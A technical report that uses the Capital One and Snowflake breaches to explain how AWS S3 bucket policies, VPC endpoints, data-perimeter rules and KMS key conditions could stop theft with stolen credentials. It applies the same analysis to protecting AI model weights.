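# Which cloud network controls and alarms would have stopped the Capital One and Snowflake thefts, and what they would do for model weights

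## How a cloud store decides whether to hand over a file

Amazon Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the branch of Amazon that rents out computers and software over the internet. Customers keep their files in buckets, named containers that each belong to one customer account. A program that needs a file sends S3 a request, and S3 returns either the file or an error. This process is automatic, and the outcome depends on the credentials behind the request and on rules the customer wrote beforehand.

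In 2019 one person copied data on about 100 million credit card applicants from the S3 buckets of Capital One, an American bank. In 2024 a small group copied data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other firms. About 165 organizations received notice that they were potentially exposed, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. In both cases the thieves used valid stolen credentials from outside the victims' networks. A company that develops AI models may keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, in the same kind of bucket. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Following one request for one file helps show which network rules and alarms would have stopped the two thefts, or would stop a theft of weights.

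### Signing the request

According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, Amazon's software handles a request by authenticating the caller, gathering the facts about the request, and then checking those facts against the customer's policies.

Authentication rests on a pair of character strings: an access key ID, which works like a username, and a secret access key. The secret itself does not travel. The caller's software uses it to derive a signing key that is good for one date, one region and one service. It then joins selected parts of the request into a text, the "string to sign", and computes a code from the two:

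signature = HMAC-SHA256(signing key, string to sign)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. S3 repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the results differ. According to AWS, the signed parts stay valid for 15 minutes from the request's timestamp, so an eavesdropper has little time to resend a captured request.

The sample signature in AWS's *Authentication methods* contains the access key ID, the date, the region, the service, the names of the signed headers (the host, the byte range and the time) and the 64-character result. It does not include the caller's location. A correct signature shows that the caller has the secret and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way, but not that the caller is the person or machine to whom Amazon issued the secret.

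### Roles and their credentials

Programs need credentials too. Developers used to write a long-term key into the program's code, where anyone who could read the code could copy the key. Amazon's alternative is the role, a set of permissions that a cloud server can take on. While the server has the role, Amazon gives it temporary keys, called role credentials, which the server's programs use to sign their requests.

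The server collects its temporary credentials from its metadata service, a small internal web service at the address 169.254.169.254. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, a program requests a path that ends in the role's name, and the reply contains an access key ID, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. AWS automatically makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

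This is better than keeping keys in code, but the same page includes a warning about a weak point. Some programs, such as HTTP proxies and some services that check web pages, fetch web addresses on behalf of other people. If an outsider can get such a program to fetch the metadata address, the program may pass the server's keys back to the outsider.

The keys then work away from the server. AWS treats such use as ordinary, for instance when a developer wants to test permissions, and requires only that the caller supply the key ID, the secret and the token together. AWS notes that temporary credentials from any region work globally. Each set expires, and nobody can extend it past its original term. This limits how long a stolen set is useful, but not where a thief can use it. A thief who can still reach the server can also collect the next set when the first expires.

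### Public and private ways in

A virtual private cloud, or VPC, is a customer's private network inside Amazon's cloud. Companies put their servers in VPCs and control the traffic that enters and leaves. Their S3 buckets are outside these networks. S3 is a separate service with its own public addresses, so a server in a VPC with no route out cannot reach it.

AWS's *Gateway endpoints* compares two ways the owner can open a route to S3. Servers can send their requests through an internet gateway to S3's public address, the same one everyone else uses. Or the owner can set up a VPC endpoint, which is a private connection from the VPC to one particular service. With either route, the traffic stays on Amazon's own network and does not cross the open internet.

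Access rules rely on the information that reaches S3 with a request. A request to the public address carries the caller's public internet address. A request through a VPC endpoint instead carries the identifiers of the endpoint and its VPC. AWS specifies, field by field, that no request carries both. Amazon's network adds this information, so a caller cannot insert a VPC identifier of their choice. A request that a thief signs and sends from a laptop at home reaches the public address, so it carries the laptop's internet address and no VPC identifier.

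S3 has two kinds of endpoint. A gateway endpoint is an entry in the VPC's routing tables. It costs nothing extra, but it works only for servers in that VPC and for buckets in the same region. An interface endpoint is a private address inside the VPC. It costs money, but AWS notes that machines in the company's own data centre can use it too, over a private line or a VPN.

Some requests still use the public address after an endpoint is set up. These include requests from servers in parts of the VPC whose routing tables lack the entry, and requests to a bucket in another region. If the owner then sets a bucket to accept only requests from the VPC, those requests will be refused, and some of the company's own servers will no longer be able to read it.

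### One refusal is enough

Once S3 has a verified caller and a list of facts, it applies the policies. A policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain actions, often on a condition such as the request's source network. Five kinds of policy matter here.

An identity policy attaches to a user or role and grants it permissions. A bucket policy attaches to one bucket and allows or denies requests to it. A VPC endpoint policy controls who may use the endpoint and which resources they may reach through it. It does not affect requests that take another route. AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3* lists full access as the default endpoint policy.

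The remaining two apply across what Amazon calls an organization, a group of accounts that a company manages together. A service control policy (SCP) limits what the identities in those accounts may do. A resource control policy (RCP) limits who may reach the resources in those accounts, and from where. AWS notes that an SCP applies only to the company's own identities, while an RCP can also stop outsiders. Neither applies to the special roles that some of Amazon's own services use, according to AWS's *Perimeter overview*.

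These policies can easily contradict one another, so there has to be a rule for combining them. AWS (2025) gives it in three parts:

- S3 refuses every request by default, except from the account's root user (its all-powerful owner login).
- A request succeeds only if some policy explicitly allows it.
- An explicit deny in any applicable policy overrides every allow.

The software looks for denials first, through all the policies at once, and if it finds one it stops there. Otherwise it checks for the necessary permissions. For a role that requests a file from a bucket in its own account, and leaving aside some optional limits on individual roles and sessions, the rule comes to this:

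access = (no policy denies) AND (RCPs allow) AND (SCPs allow) AND (identity policy OR bucket policy allows)

When the caller and the bucket belong to different accounts, both accounts have to give permission, not just one. A request through a VPC endpoint also needs the endpoint policy to allow it. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* explains that the bucket's owner can still deny access to a file in the bucket, even if another account uploaded the file and owns it.

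A server's role has an identity policy that allows it to read the bucket, because reading the bucket is the server's job. If a thief steals the role's credential and no policy contains a denial that matches the request, S3 returns the file to the thief just as it would to the server. Removing the permission would stop the thief, but it would also stop the server. The owner instead needs a denial whose condition is true of the thief's requests and false of the server's. That condition can use the network a request comes from, provided the thief is on a different network from the server. It can't use the caller's name, the permissions or the file, because those are the same in both cases.

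A source restriction is a rule that refuses a request because of the network or address it comes from, whatever credentials it carries. Without such a rule, S3 still receives information about the request's network, but that information doesn't affect whether S3 grants the request.

### Amazon's six objectives

Amazon recommends a wider scheme of which source restrictions are one part. A data perimeter is a set of policies that allow access only by trusted identities, to trusted resources, from expected networks. The AWS overview writes it as a logical condition:

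access inside the perimeter ⇒ trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

The arrow runs one way only. A request that meets all three tests still needs an ordinary permission from somewhere.

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines trusted identities as the users and roles in the company's accounts, trusted resources as the resources those accounts own, and expected networks as the company's VPCs and data centres. Each definition also includes Amazon's services when they act for the company, and a company may need to add business partners. Each of the three tests applies from two sides, which makes six objectives.

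| Perimeter | Objective | Policy type | Applied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only trusted identities can reach the company's resources | RCP | Resources |
| Identity | Only trusted identities can send requests from the company's network | VPC endpoint policy | Network |
| Resource | The company's identities can reach only trusted resources | SCP | Identities |
| Resource | Requests from the company's network can reach only trusted resources | VPC endpoint policy | Network |
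| Network | The company's identities can reach resources only from expected networks | SCP | Identities |
| Network | The company's resources accept requests only from expected networks | RCP | Resources |

A bucket policy can do the work of an RCP for a single bucket.

In the table's terms, the thief with the laptop is using a trusted identity to reach a trusted resource, because the stolen role and the bucket both belong to the company. The VPC endpoint policies don't apply, because the request never goes through an endpoint. A company could therefore have four of the six objectives fully in force and still not stop this theft, since only the two in the network perimeter can make S3 refuse the request.

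### Egress control and source restriction

Much security equipment is designed to stop data from leaving. An egress control limits what may leave a network, by destination or by volume. A firewall that blocks connections to unknown websites is one example. A VPC endpoint policy is another, since it governs requests on their way out of the VPC. The store itself applies a source restriction, which allows or refuses a request based on where it started.

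AWS gives the example of a developer who mistakenly copies a cloud server's credentials into an email, and the credentials reach someone who should not have them. If that person uses them at home to sign a request for a customer file, the request goes straight from the home to S3 and the file comes straight back. Nothing crosses the company's network, so even the best egress control has nothing to inspect. A source restriction on the bucket would refuse the first request.

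The second case is an employee who plans to leave for a competitor. On a company server, the employee reads a customer file they need for their job. They then upload a copy to a bucket in their personal Amazon account, signing the request with that account's keys. AWS says a data perimeter should prevent this use of non-corporate credentials to reach non-corporate resources. The source restriction doesn't prevent it, because the read came from an expected network and the employee sets the rules for the bucket that receives the copy. An egress control can stop the upload, for instance a VPC endpoint policy that allows only requests from the company's identities to the company's buckets. If the employee used a file-sharing site outside Amazon instead, that policy would not apply, and the company would need a firewall or a filtering proxy.

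If a source restriction blocks the person with the emailed keys, they may still find a way to run commands on the company's server. Their requests would then come from an expected network, and S3 would grant them. But the file would be on a machine inside the VPC, and the intruder would have to send it out through the company's network, where an egress control can act on it.

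## How the data left Capital One and Snowflake's customers

Paige Thompson, a Seattle systems engineer who had worked for Amazon's cloud business in 2015 and 2016, copied the Capital One data. Most of the public detail comes from two court papers. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) contains a sworn statement by Joel Martini, the FBI agent in charge of the case, who relied heavily on Capital One's logs. The same office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) adds details of how she found her victims and where the data went. Both papers give the prosecution's case before trial, and a jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

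### Three commands at Capital One

The theft had five steps.

1. Thompson built and ran scanners that checked the public side of servers that companies rented from Amazon. She was looking for badly configured web application firewalls, which are filters that screen requests on their way to a website. The faulty ones let commands from outside reach the server and run there.
2. She sent a command to Capital One's firewall server and received the credentials of the server's role. Martini masked part of the role's name, which ends in "WAF-Role".
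3. She used the role credentials to list Capital One's buckets. The list had more than 700 names.
4. She ran a "sync" command, which copies the files in a bucket to a folder on another machine. It worked on the buckets that the role had permission to read.
5. The files arrived on a server that she kept at her home.

Neither court paper explains how she got the server's keys in step 2. Most likely the server relayed her request to its metadata service, the weak point AWS warns about. In November 2019, after the theft, Amazon introduced a version of the metadata service that is much harder to reach through such a relay.

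Martini took the dates and addresses from Capital One's logs.

| Date in 2019 | Source of the commands | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 46.246.35.99 (IPredator) | An attempt to reach Capital One's data |
| 22 March | Tor exit nodes | Several bucket listings |
| 22 March | 46.246.38.224 (IPredator), for a number of the commands | Sync commands, which copied files that included credit card applications |
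| 21 April | 46.246.35.103 (IPredator) | Another bucket listing |

IPredator sells a virtual private network (VPN) service, which relays a customer's traffic through its own servers so that a website sees IPredator's address instead of the customer's. Tor is an anonymity network that passes traffic through several computers in turn, so a website sees only the address of the last one, the exit node. Martini confirmed from public records that IPredator controlled the three 46.246 addresses, but he only "believed" that the others were Tor exit nodes. In a June 2019 chat, Thompson described her own route as IPredator, then Tor, then S3.

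According to Capital One, WAF-Role did not normally list buckets. Thompson also used the role to read files it did not usually open. The U.S. Attorney's Office complaint describes one file that Thompson copied on 22 March, which the role opened at no other time between 1 January and 20 July 2019.

The complaint contains no sync command after 22 March, and it mentions malicious activity on 19 April without describing it. On 21 April Thompson listed the buckets again. A file with that date on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contained the list and the code for all three commands. Role credentials last only hours, so the keys from March had expired. She must have collected a new set, so the hole in the firewall was still open a month after the copying.

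Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July, 117 days after the data was copied. A stranger had found the GitHub file and emailed the bank's address for security reports. Capital One then tried the three commands and found that they worked.

### What Capital One lost

The stolen files mostly concerned credit card applications. Capital One had encrypted or tokenized some fields, such as Social Security numbers. Tokenizing replaces a value with a meaningless stand-in and stores the real value elsewhere, so a thief who copies the file gets only the stand-in. The bank had not tokenized names, addresses, dates of birth or credit histories. It reported that the stolen data also included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers, which the tokenizing had presumably missed.

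Neither court paper gives the volume of data in bytes, so the best available measure is the number of people. Martini wrote in 2019 of tens of millions of applications, and the U.S. Attorney's Office indictment of 2021 put the number of applicants at about 100 million. If each applicant's record took up one kilobyte, roughly a paragraph of plain text, the total would be 100 gigabytes, which fits easily on a home computer. This is only a guess at the scale, because some of the data was compressed and Thompson may have copied much else besides the applications.

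Thompson took data from more than 30 organizations, including Capital One and a company that sells data and threat protection. She also used some victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency for herself.

### Passwords for Snowflake accounts

The Snowflake thieves had passwords, so they did not need a faulty server. In August 2026, Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to his part in the thefts. Brian Krebs, a security journalist who has followed the group since 2024, names the American soldier Cameron Wagenius as an admitted co-conspirator and John Erin Binns as an alleged one in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026). Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigated several of the thefts and tracks the group as UNC5537.

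The Snowflake thieves targeted accounts with weak logins. According to *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (Krebs, 2024), they learned at the end of 2023 that many large companies kept customer data in Snowflake accounts protected by little more than a username and password. They then searched darknet markets for stolen Snowflake logins.

The technical steps come from Mandiant's report of June 2024, which CyberMaterial's *UNC5537* restates closely.

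1. Infostealer malware, which collects saved passwords from an infected computer, took the logins of Snowflake customers.
2. The thieves logged in with a username and password, mostly from addresses of two VPN services, Mullvad and Private Internet Access.
3. They explored the account with a tool that Mandiant calls FROSTBITE and with DBeaver Ultimate, an ordinary program for managing databases.
4. They ran SHOW TABLES to list the databases and tables.
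5. They ran CREATE TEMPORARY STAGE to make a stage, a place where Snowflake can write files. A temporary stage disappears when the user's session ends.
6. They ran COPY INTO to write the contents of tables to the stage as files, and compressed the files with GZIP to make them smaller.
7. They ran GET to download the files to a folder on a machine of their own. For the downloads they used rented servers at ALEXHOST, a Moldovan hosting company whose network has the number AS200019.

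Afterwards they kept the stolen data on servers rented from several other companies and on MEGA, a file storage service. They demanded money from the victims and advertised data for sale.

The malware in step 1 infected machines outside Snowflake's own systems. CyberMaterial (2024) reports that some belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. The oldest infection that Mandiant linked to a login in the campaign dated from November 2020. Mandiant told TechTarget that in many cases customers had not changed the stolen passwords for as long as four years, so old passwords still worked in 2024. The affected accounts also did not require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), and the customers did not use network allow lists, which would have limited logins to trusted addresses. Changing the passwords or using either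 of these controls could have interrupted step 2. *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Snowflake has since made multi-factor authentication compulsory on all accounts.

FROSTBITE had .NET and Java versions, both of which used Snowflake's standard connection software. Mandiant saw it collect lists of users, current roles, IP addresses, session IDs and organization names. Investigators never recovered a complete copy, so it may have had other functions.

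Mandiant (2024), in a guide for customers searching their own logs, describes one victim's case in more detail. The thieves first explored with DBeaver, mainly through SHOW commands, and used a Java program for more precise queries. They copied the data in bulk with SnowSQL, Snowflake's own command-line program. Before choosing a table, they used SHOW GRANT to check that the stolen account could read it. Mandiant also saw them run several thousand duplicate queries over three separate days. The work was therefore repetitive and partly automated, but it used commands available to any Snowflake user.

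The published accounts name the thieves' network providers but seldom their IP addresses. Snowflake did circulate a list of IP addresses and characteristics of the thieves' software, according to the security company Hunters.

### Where the copied tables went first

Some later accounts describe steps 5 to 7 differently. *Threat landscape*, an online guide to Snowflake security, says the thieves used COPY INTO to send the data to an external stage in S3 storage they controlled. An external stage is a link from Snowflake to a storage bucket outside Snowflake. An internal stage is Snowflake's own file area, from which a user can download files. The difference affects which controls apply, because Snowflake's servers would have sent the data out to the thieves' bucket if the stage was external, whereas the thieves had to connect to Snowflake's storage and fetch the data if it was internal.

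Mandiant's account supports the view that the thieves used an internal stage. Mandiant reports that they used GET to move the files from the temporary stages to local folders, and GET works only on internal stages. They would also have had no reason to fetch the data through Snowflake if it had already been in their own bucket.

The confusion is understandable because COPY INTO can write to either kind of stage, and the restatement of Mandiant's report mentions both when it explains the command. Mandiant also gave customers a query that lists external stages, so that they could look for any they did not recognize. This was a sensible precaution, but it is not evidence that the thieves used an external stage. They may have used one at a victim that Mandiant did not investigate.

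The thieves also downloaded individual tables of interest with SELECT, the basic command for reading a table. SELECT returns rows directly to the user without using a stage, so a control that covers only stages would not stop these downloads.

### The number of victims

Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organizations by June 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Other press accounts treated that figure as a count of thefts. Pernet (2024), in *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, wrote that the group had taken data from about 165 organizations, which went further than the notices.

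The guilty plea made the larger claim more credible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* puts the number of customers whose data the conspirators compromised at "at least 165". It dates the crimes from February to October 2024, whereas early reports had the campaign starting in April. The thieves downloaded terabytes of data and stole billions of records, including call histories, bank details, payroll records and passport numbers. They collected more than $2.5 million in ransom. The victim companies lost over $9.5 million, not counting the losses of at least 100 million of their own customers.

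The Department does not say how many terabytes were taken from each victim, and "compromised" may include some customers whose data the thieves could read but did not copy. The largest known loss was at AT&T. Krebs reported that the thieves took the phone and text message records of roughly 110 million people, nearly all of the company's customers.

The exact amount of data stolen from each customer may never be known. After discussions with Snowflake, Mandiant warned investigators not to rely on the byte counts in Snowflake's logs when telling a client how much data was stolen. A customer may also be unable to recover a stage the thieves deleted, although the logs still show that it existed.

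### The networks that the data crossed

| Part of the theft | Capital One | Snowflake's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the credentials | From Capital One's firewall server to Thompson | From infected computers to the operators of the malware |
| Sending the commands | From IPredator and Tor addresses to Amazon | Mostly from Mullvad and Private Internet Access addresses to Snowflake |
| Copying the data in bulk | From S3 through IPredator to Thompson's home | From Snowflake's internal stage to servers at ALEXHOST |
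| Keeping the data | Thompson's home server | Other rented servers and MEGA |

The bulk copy did not pass through the victim's own network in either theft. In the Snowflake theft, the tables and the internal stage were both in Snowflake's cloud. The thieves used the GET command to download the files from there to their machine without going through the customer's offices or data centres.

The route the Capital One files took is partly an inference. S3 returns a file to the address that requested it. Thompson sent at least some of the sync commands from an IPredator address, so those files went from S3 to IPredator, whose servers are in Sweden, and then back across the Atlantic to Seattle. However, Martini wrote in the U.S. Attorney's Office complaint that the suspicious connections all involved unusual communications through the firewall to the server, which could suggest that the files came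 out through the firewall too.

The direct route is still the more likely one, because once Thompson had the keys, she did not need the server to use S3. The U.S. Attorney's Office indictment also describes her obtaining the credentials from the server and then using them to copy data from the buckets to her home.

The credentials did leave through Capital One's server in step 2, but they were only a few lines of text. A control that monitored for large transfers out of the bank's network would have had almost nothing to measure, even though the whole theft was very large.

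### Two tests for a control

The first test is whether the control would have stopped or flagged the recorded attack if the company had already switched it on and configured it correctly. A control stops the attack if it blocks an essential step before the data is gone, and flags it if it raises an alarm that somebody could act on. The only copying at Capital One that Martini dated took place on 22 March, so an alarm the next morning would have been too late to save those files, but far better than learning of the theft from a stranger's email in July.

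The second test is whether the control would still work against an attacker who noticed it and adapted. This attacker has the same stolen credentials and skills, and tries another address, tool or route when a request fails. The attacker does not have an administrator's powers, since an administrator could remove the control.

A block on IPredator's addresses shows why both tests are necessary. It would have refused the sync commands from 46.246.38.224, so it does fairly well on the first test. It fails the second, because Thompson was already using Tor on the same day and could have subscribed to another VPN.

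A rule that accepts requests only from the company's own network is much harder to get around, because the attacker has to find a way to send requests from inside it. Thompson may have been able to do this at some of her victims, since she was already running her mining programs on their servers. It would have been harder for the Snowflake thieves, because a password bought on a darknet market does not give the buyer access to a computer on the customer's network.

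## Bucket policies that answer only known networks

A bucket's owner can restrict reads to known networks with a single deny statement in the bucket policy. S3 then rejects any read, even one made with valid credentials, unless it comes from a VPC, a VPC endpoint or a range of internet addresses on the owner's list.

The bucket policy has to deny requests from unknown networks. If it had only allowed requests from known ones, WAF-Role, the Capital One role that Thompson used, would have kept any access its identity policy already gave it.

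### A short policy and its four conditions

This policy protects an imaginary bucket called card-applications.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Sid": "RefuseReadsFromUnknownNetworks",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject*", "s3:ListBucket*"],
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:s3:::card-applications",
      "arn:aws:s3:::card-applications/*"
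    ],
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d"},
      "NotIpAddress": {"aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24"},
      "BoolIfExists": {
        "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false",
        "aws:ViaAWSService": "false"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The asterisk after "Principal" makes the denial apply to every caller. The two actions are reading a file (including its older versions) and listing the files in this bucket. A sync command needs both because it lists the bucket's contents and then fetches each file.

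It is easy to deny the wrong actions in a bucket policy. The sample policies in AWS's *How do I allow only specific VPC endpoints or IP addresses to...* deny only uploads, so copying one unchanged would not have stopped Thompson from downloading data.

The "Condition" block contains four tests, and S3 refuses the request only if all four are true.

- `aws:SourceVpc` is the identifier of the VPC whose endpoint the request came through. The test is true if this is not the company's VPC, here vpc-0a1b2c3d. An owner who wants to list a single endpoint can use `aws:SourceVpce` instead.
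- `aws:SourceIp` is the caller's public internet address. The test is true if the address is outside 203.0.113.0/24, a block of 256 addresses that stands for the company's offices.
- `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` records whether one of Amazon's own services is making the request under its own identity. The test is true if not.
- `aws:ViaAWSService` records whether one of Amazon's services is making the request on a customer's behalf, with the customer's permissions. Again, the test is true if not.

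The last two conditions are exceptions for services that work from Amazon's networks. CloudTrail, which records the requests made in a customer's account, uses its own identity to write its logs to a bucket. The sample policy refuses only reads, so it wouldn't block those writes, but an owner who extended the denial to uploads would need the exception. Athena, which runs queries on files in S3, reads the files in the name of the employee who sent the query. According to AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025), Athena's requests do not keep the VPC identifier of the employee's original request, so S3 would refuse them without the fourth condition.

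### When a value is missing

No request includes both a VPC identifier and a public address, so at least one of the first two values is always missing. Whether the policy works therefore depends on how Amazon's software handles a missing value.

According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, when a request lacks the value being tested, an ordinary condition such as "the VPC equals X" is false and a negated condition such as "the VPC does not equal X" is true. A request with no VPC identifier therefore counts as coming from outside the company's VPC, which is what the owner wants.

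Amazon also offers a variant of each operator, ending in "IfExists", that makes the condition true when the value is missing. This makes no difference in a denial with a negated condition, but it can make a permission dangerously broad. If an owner uses the variant to allow requests whose VPC equals the company's, and adds no other test, the policy also allows requests from a thief's laptop because they have no VPC identifier.

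The sample policy does need "IfExists" for the two service conditions, because they aren't negated. AWS notes that anonymous requests have no value for `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`. With the plain operator, that condition would be false and the denial wouldn't apply to an anonymous request. This would matter if the bucket was also open to the public by mistake.

The two network conditions also have to be in the same statement. If the owner put them in two separate denials, the first would block the offices, whose requests have no VPC identifier, and the second would block the company's servers, whose requests have no public address when they go through an endpoint.

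### Running the 2019 request through the policy

On 22 March 2019 Thompson sent sync commands from 46.246.38.224 using valid credentials for WAF-Role. Suppose the bucket had the sample policy, with Capital One's own VPC and office addresses filled in, and the firewall server normally reached S3 through a VPC endpoint. The table compares Thompson's request with one from the server.

| Test | Thompson's request | The firewall server's request |
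|---|---|---|
| VPC is not the company's | True, because there is no VPC identifier | False, because it has the company's VPC identifier |
| Address is not the company's | True, because 46.246.38.224 belongs to IPredator | True, because there is no public address |
| Caller is not an Amazon service | True, because the caller is WAF-Role | True, because the caller is WAF-Role |
| No Amazon service is acting for the caller | True | True |
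| Outcome | All four are true, so S3 refuses | One is false, so the denial does not apply |

Nothing denies the server's request, so WAF-Role's ordinary permission applies and S3 returns the file. S3 refuses Thompson's first request, to list the bucket's files, so the sync command has nothing to copy.

If the server had used the public route, the request would have carried the server's public IP address. The owner could have added that address to the list, and the outcome would have been the same.

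Another VPN or a Tor exit node would not have helped Thompson either, since every address outside the list gets the same refusal.

Capital One could have written the essential part of this policy, because the conditions it needs were almost four years old when Thompson copied the data. AWS's *Introducing Amazon VPC Endpoints for Amazon S3* announced on 11 May 2015 that customers could require that requests to their buckets come from a VPC through an endpoint. AWS's blog post introducing the feature, *New*, names `aws:SourceVpc` and `aws:SourceVpce` as the conditions to use.

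On 4 May 2021, AWS introduced the exception for services that use their own identity (AWS, 2021), so a bucket owner in 2019 could not have used it. A denial with the VPC condition alone still gives the same two outcomes as the table, since that condition is true for Thompson and false for the server. But it would also have refused requests from office staff and from services such as Athena.

### What the policy leaves open

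A bucket policy would not have stopped Thompson's first use of the stolen credentials, which was to get a list of more than 700 Capital One buckets. The permission for this is `s3:ListAllMyBuckets` (`s3:ListBucket`, despite its name, lists the files in one bucket). A sample in AWS's guide grants `s3:ListAllMyBuckets` on all of S3, because the request does not concern any one bucket. S3 therefore has no bucket policy to check.

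Bucket names are much less useful to a thief than the files, though they may show where to look. WAF-Role did not normally list buckets, so Capital One could have removed the role's permission to do so without disrupting the server. It could also have put a network condition on the role, or on all of the company's roles at once with an SCP.

The exception for services such as Athena is another gap. A thief whose stolen role is allowed to use Athena could send it a query from anywhere, and Athena would read the bucket from Amazon's network. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* warns that Athena can write its results to a bucket owned by anyone, and suggests naming the permitted services with `aws:CalledVia` instead of exempting them all. That helps only if Athena is not on the list. A company that uses Athena should also limit which roles can use it and from which networks. Nothing in the court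 papers suggests that Thompson tried this.

More seriously, an attacker who can send requests from inside the listed network satisfies the rule. Each request reaches S3 with the company's VPC identifier, and S3 cannot detect that an outsider sent it.

A bucket policy that allowed requests only from known networks might not have stopped the Capital One theft. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office complaint, the faulty firewall let outside commands reach a server and run there. If that server needed to read the bucket, the policy would have had to allow its network. Thompson might then have made the server send the S3 requests for her, just as she had made it return its credentials.

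Her mining programs show that she could work from inside some victims' networks. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office indictment, she ran them on the servers of a call-centre technology company, an education technology company and others from 10 March 2019 or earlier until at least 5 August, so they were running when she copied the Capital One data. The mining charge does not name Capital One, and the bank's firewall may have let her do less than the other victims' firewalls did.

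Even so, the policy would have made the theft harder, because every file would have had to leave through the bank's network, where an egress control could have blocked it. Thompson was scanning for any company with the same fault, so she might have moved on if her requests had been denied. An attacker who wanted Capital One's data in particular would have had good reason to try again from the server.

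Amazon has since added a way to tighten the rule inside a VPC. AWS describes two values that record the VPC and private address of the server that received a set of role credentials. An owner can refuse requests that come from a different VPC or private address. This stops an intruder on one of the company's servers from using credentials stolen from another, but it does not stop requests sent through the server that received the credentials.

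### Encryption, and a second rule on the key

Encryption at rest means that the store keeps files in scrambled form. Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) can hold the keys. AWS describes what happens when a role called data-reader asks for a file encrypted this way:

1. S3 checks that data-reader may read the file.
2. S3 asks KMS, in data-reader's name, to decrypt it.
3. KMS checks that data-reader may use the key.
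4. S3 returns the file in readable form.

S3 decrypts the file, so the caller never has to contact KMS. The encryption protects the file from someone who copies the stored data without going through S3, and from a role that may read the file but not use the key. It doesn't stop a thief with the credentials of a role that can do both, because S3 decrypts the file for the thief too. Any server that reads encrypted files through S3 needs both permissions, so anyone who steals its credentials gets both. Capital One's tokenized fields were safer because decrypting the file revealed only substitute values.

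A key has its own policy, however, and the owner can put a network condition there. Suppose one of Capital One's 700 buckets had no network rule, but its files were encrypted with a key whose policy had one. S3 would accept Thompson's request and send KMS a request to decrypt the file. According to AWS, when the original request comes over the public route, the request to KMS carries the same public address. KMS would reject the request because it carried the address 46.246.38.224, and Thompson would get an error instead of the file. One key can serve many buckets, so its network condition can protect the files in a bucket where somebody forgot to add a rule.

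Copying the bucket's VPC condition onto the key would lock out the company's own firewall server. When that server reads a file through an endpoint, S3 does not pass the server's VPC identifier to KMS. With `aws:SourceVpc` missing, the copied deny condition would count as true, and KMS would refuse the request.

AWS's *How do I resolve Access Denied errors when I use an IP-restricted...* covers a similar failure, an address limit on a role that stops it from downloading encrypted files. It recommends exempting requests that an Amazon service makes on the caller's behalf. That is reasonable on a role, because the limit still applies to the role's direct request to S3. The same exemption on a KMS key would have let Thompson's request through, because that request would also have reached KMS through S3.

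A better rule for the key would refuse a request only if it has a public address and that address is not on the company's list. Amazon's "Null" operator can test whether the address is present. Requests that began in the VPC should have no public address at KMS, so they would pass.

An owner should test this before relying on it, because Amazon's documentation is inconsistent about which IP address KMS checks. AWS's guide to conditions on encryption keys describes a decryption request that comes from an address in Amazon's infrastructure rather than from the user's address. That example involves a disk attached to a server, which may explain the difference. But the help page about failed downloads covers S3, and the failure it describes is hard to explain if S3 passes the user's address to KMS unchanged.

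The company's programs can avoid the problem by decrypting the files themselves. S3 then stores and returns only encrypted data, and the programs request the key from KMS directly, through a VPC endpoint. This request does include a VPC identifier, so the simple VPC condition works on the key. A thief outside the network could download the file but not read it. However, the company has to change every program that uses the files.

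### What goes wrong in use

The best-known accident is a lockout, and AWS warns that an owner can lose access to the bucket if its policy denies all S3 actions. That denial includes changes to the policy, so an administrator on an unlisted network cannot remove it. Requests from Amazon's web console can also fail, because they may come from an administrator's home address instead of the VPC. The sample policy avoids a full lockout by denying only reads, but a thief with an administrator's credentials could then delete the policy from anywhere.

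Even the people who document negated conditions get them wrong. One sample on the same help page lists 192.168.0.0/24 and 172.16.0.0/24 under `aws:SourceIp`. Those are private addresses, and AWS states elsewhere that this condition works only with public ones. No request can match, so the policy would refuse every upload. AWS's encryption guide shows a denial with "NotIpAddress" and says it blocks the listed range, when it actually blocks everything else.

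A correct policy can also start blocking legitimate requests when the network changes. If the owner has listed a server by its public address and a colleague later sets up a VPC endpoint, the server's requests no longer carry that address, so S3 refuses them. The same can happen when an office moves to IPv6, the newer form of internet address, and the list contains only the old form.

Owners also tend to forget who else uses a bucket:

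- A business partner may read files from its own network. The owner has to add the partner's addresses or exempt its role.
- Some of Amazon's services run a customer's programs on networks that Amazon owns. AWS gives the examples of Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, and SageMaker notebooks, which data scientists use. These programs use ordinary roles, so neither service exception covers them. The company can configure both to run in its own VPC.
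- A server may need a bucket in another region, which an ordinary S3 endpoint does not reach. The company can send such requests through a proxy or an endpoint in the other region, and then has to list that network as well.
- Employees take laptops home. They can connect through the company's VPN, or use a virtual desktop that runs inside the VPC.

Each exception weakens the policy. The riskiest exception is one that exempts a role by name, because it lets that role's credentials work from anywhere. If Capital One had exempted WAF-Role to fix a broken connection, the policy would not have stopped Thompson.

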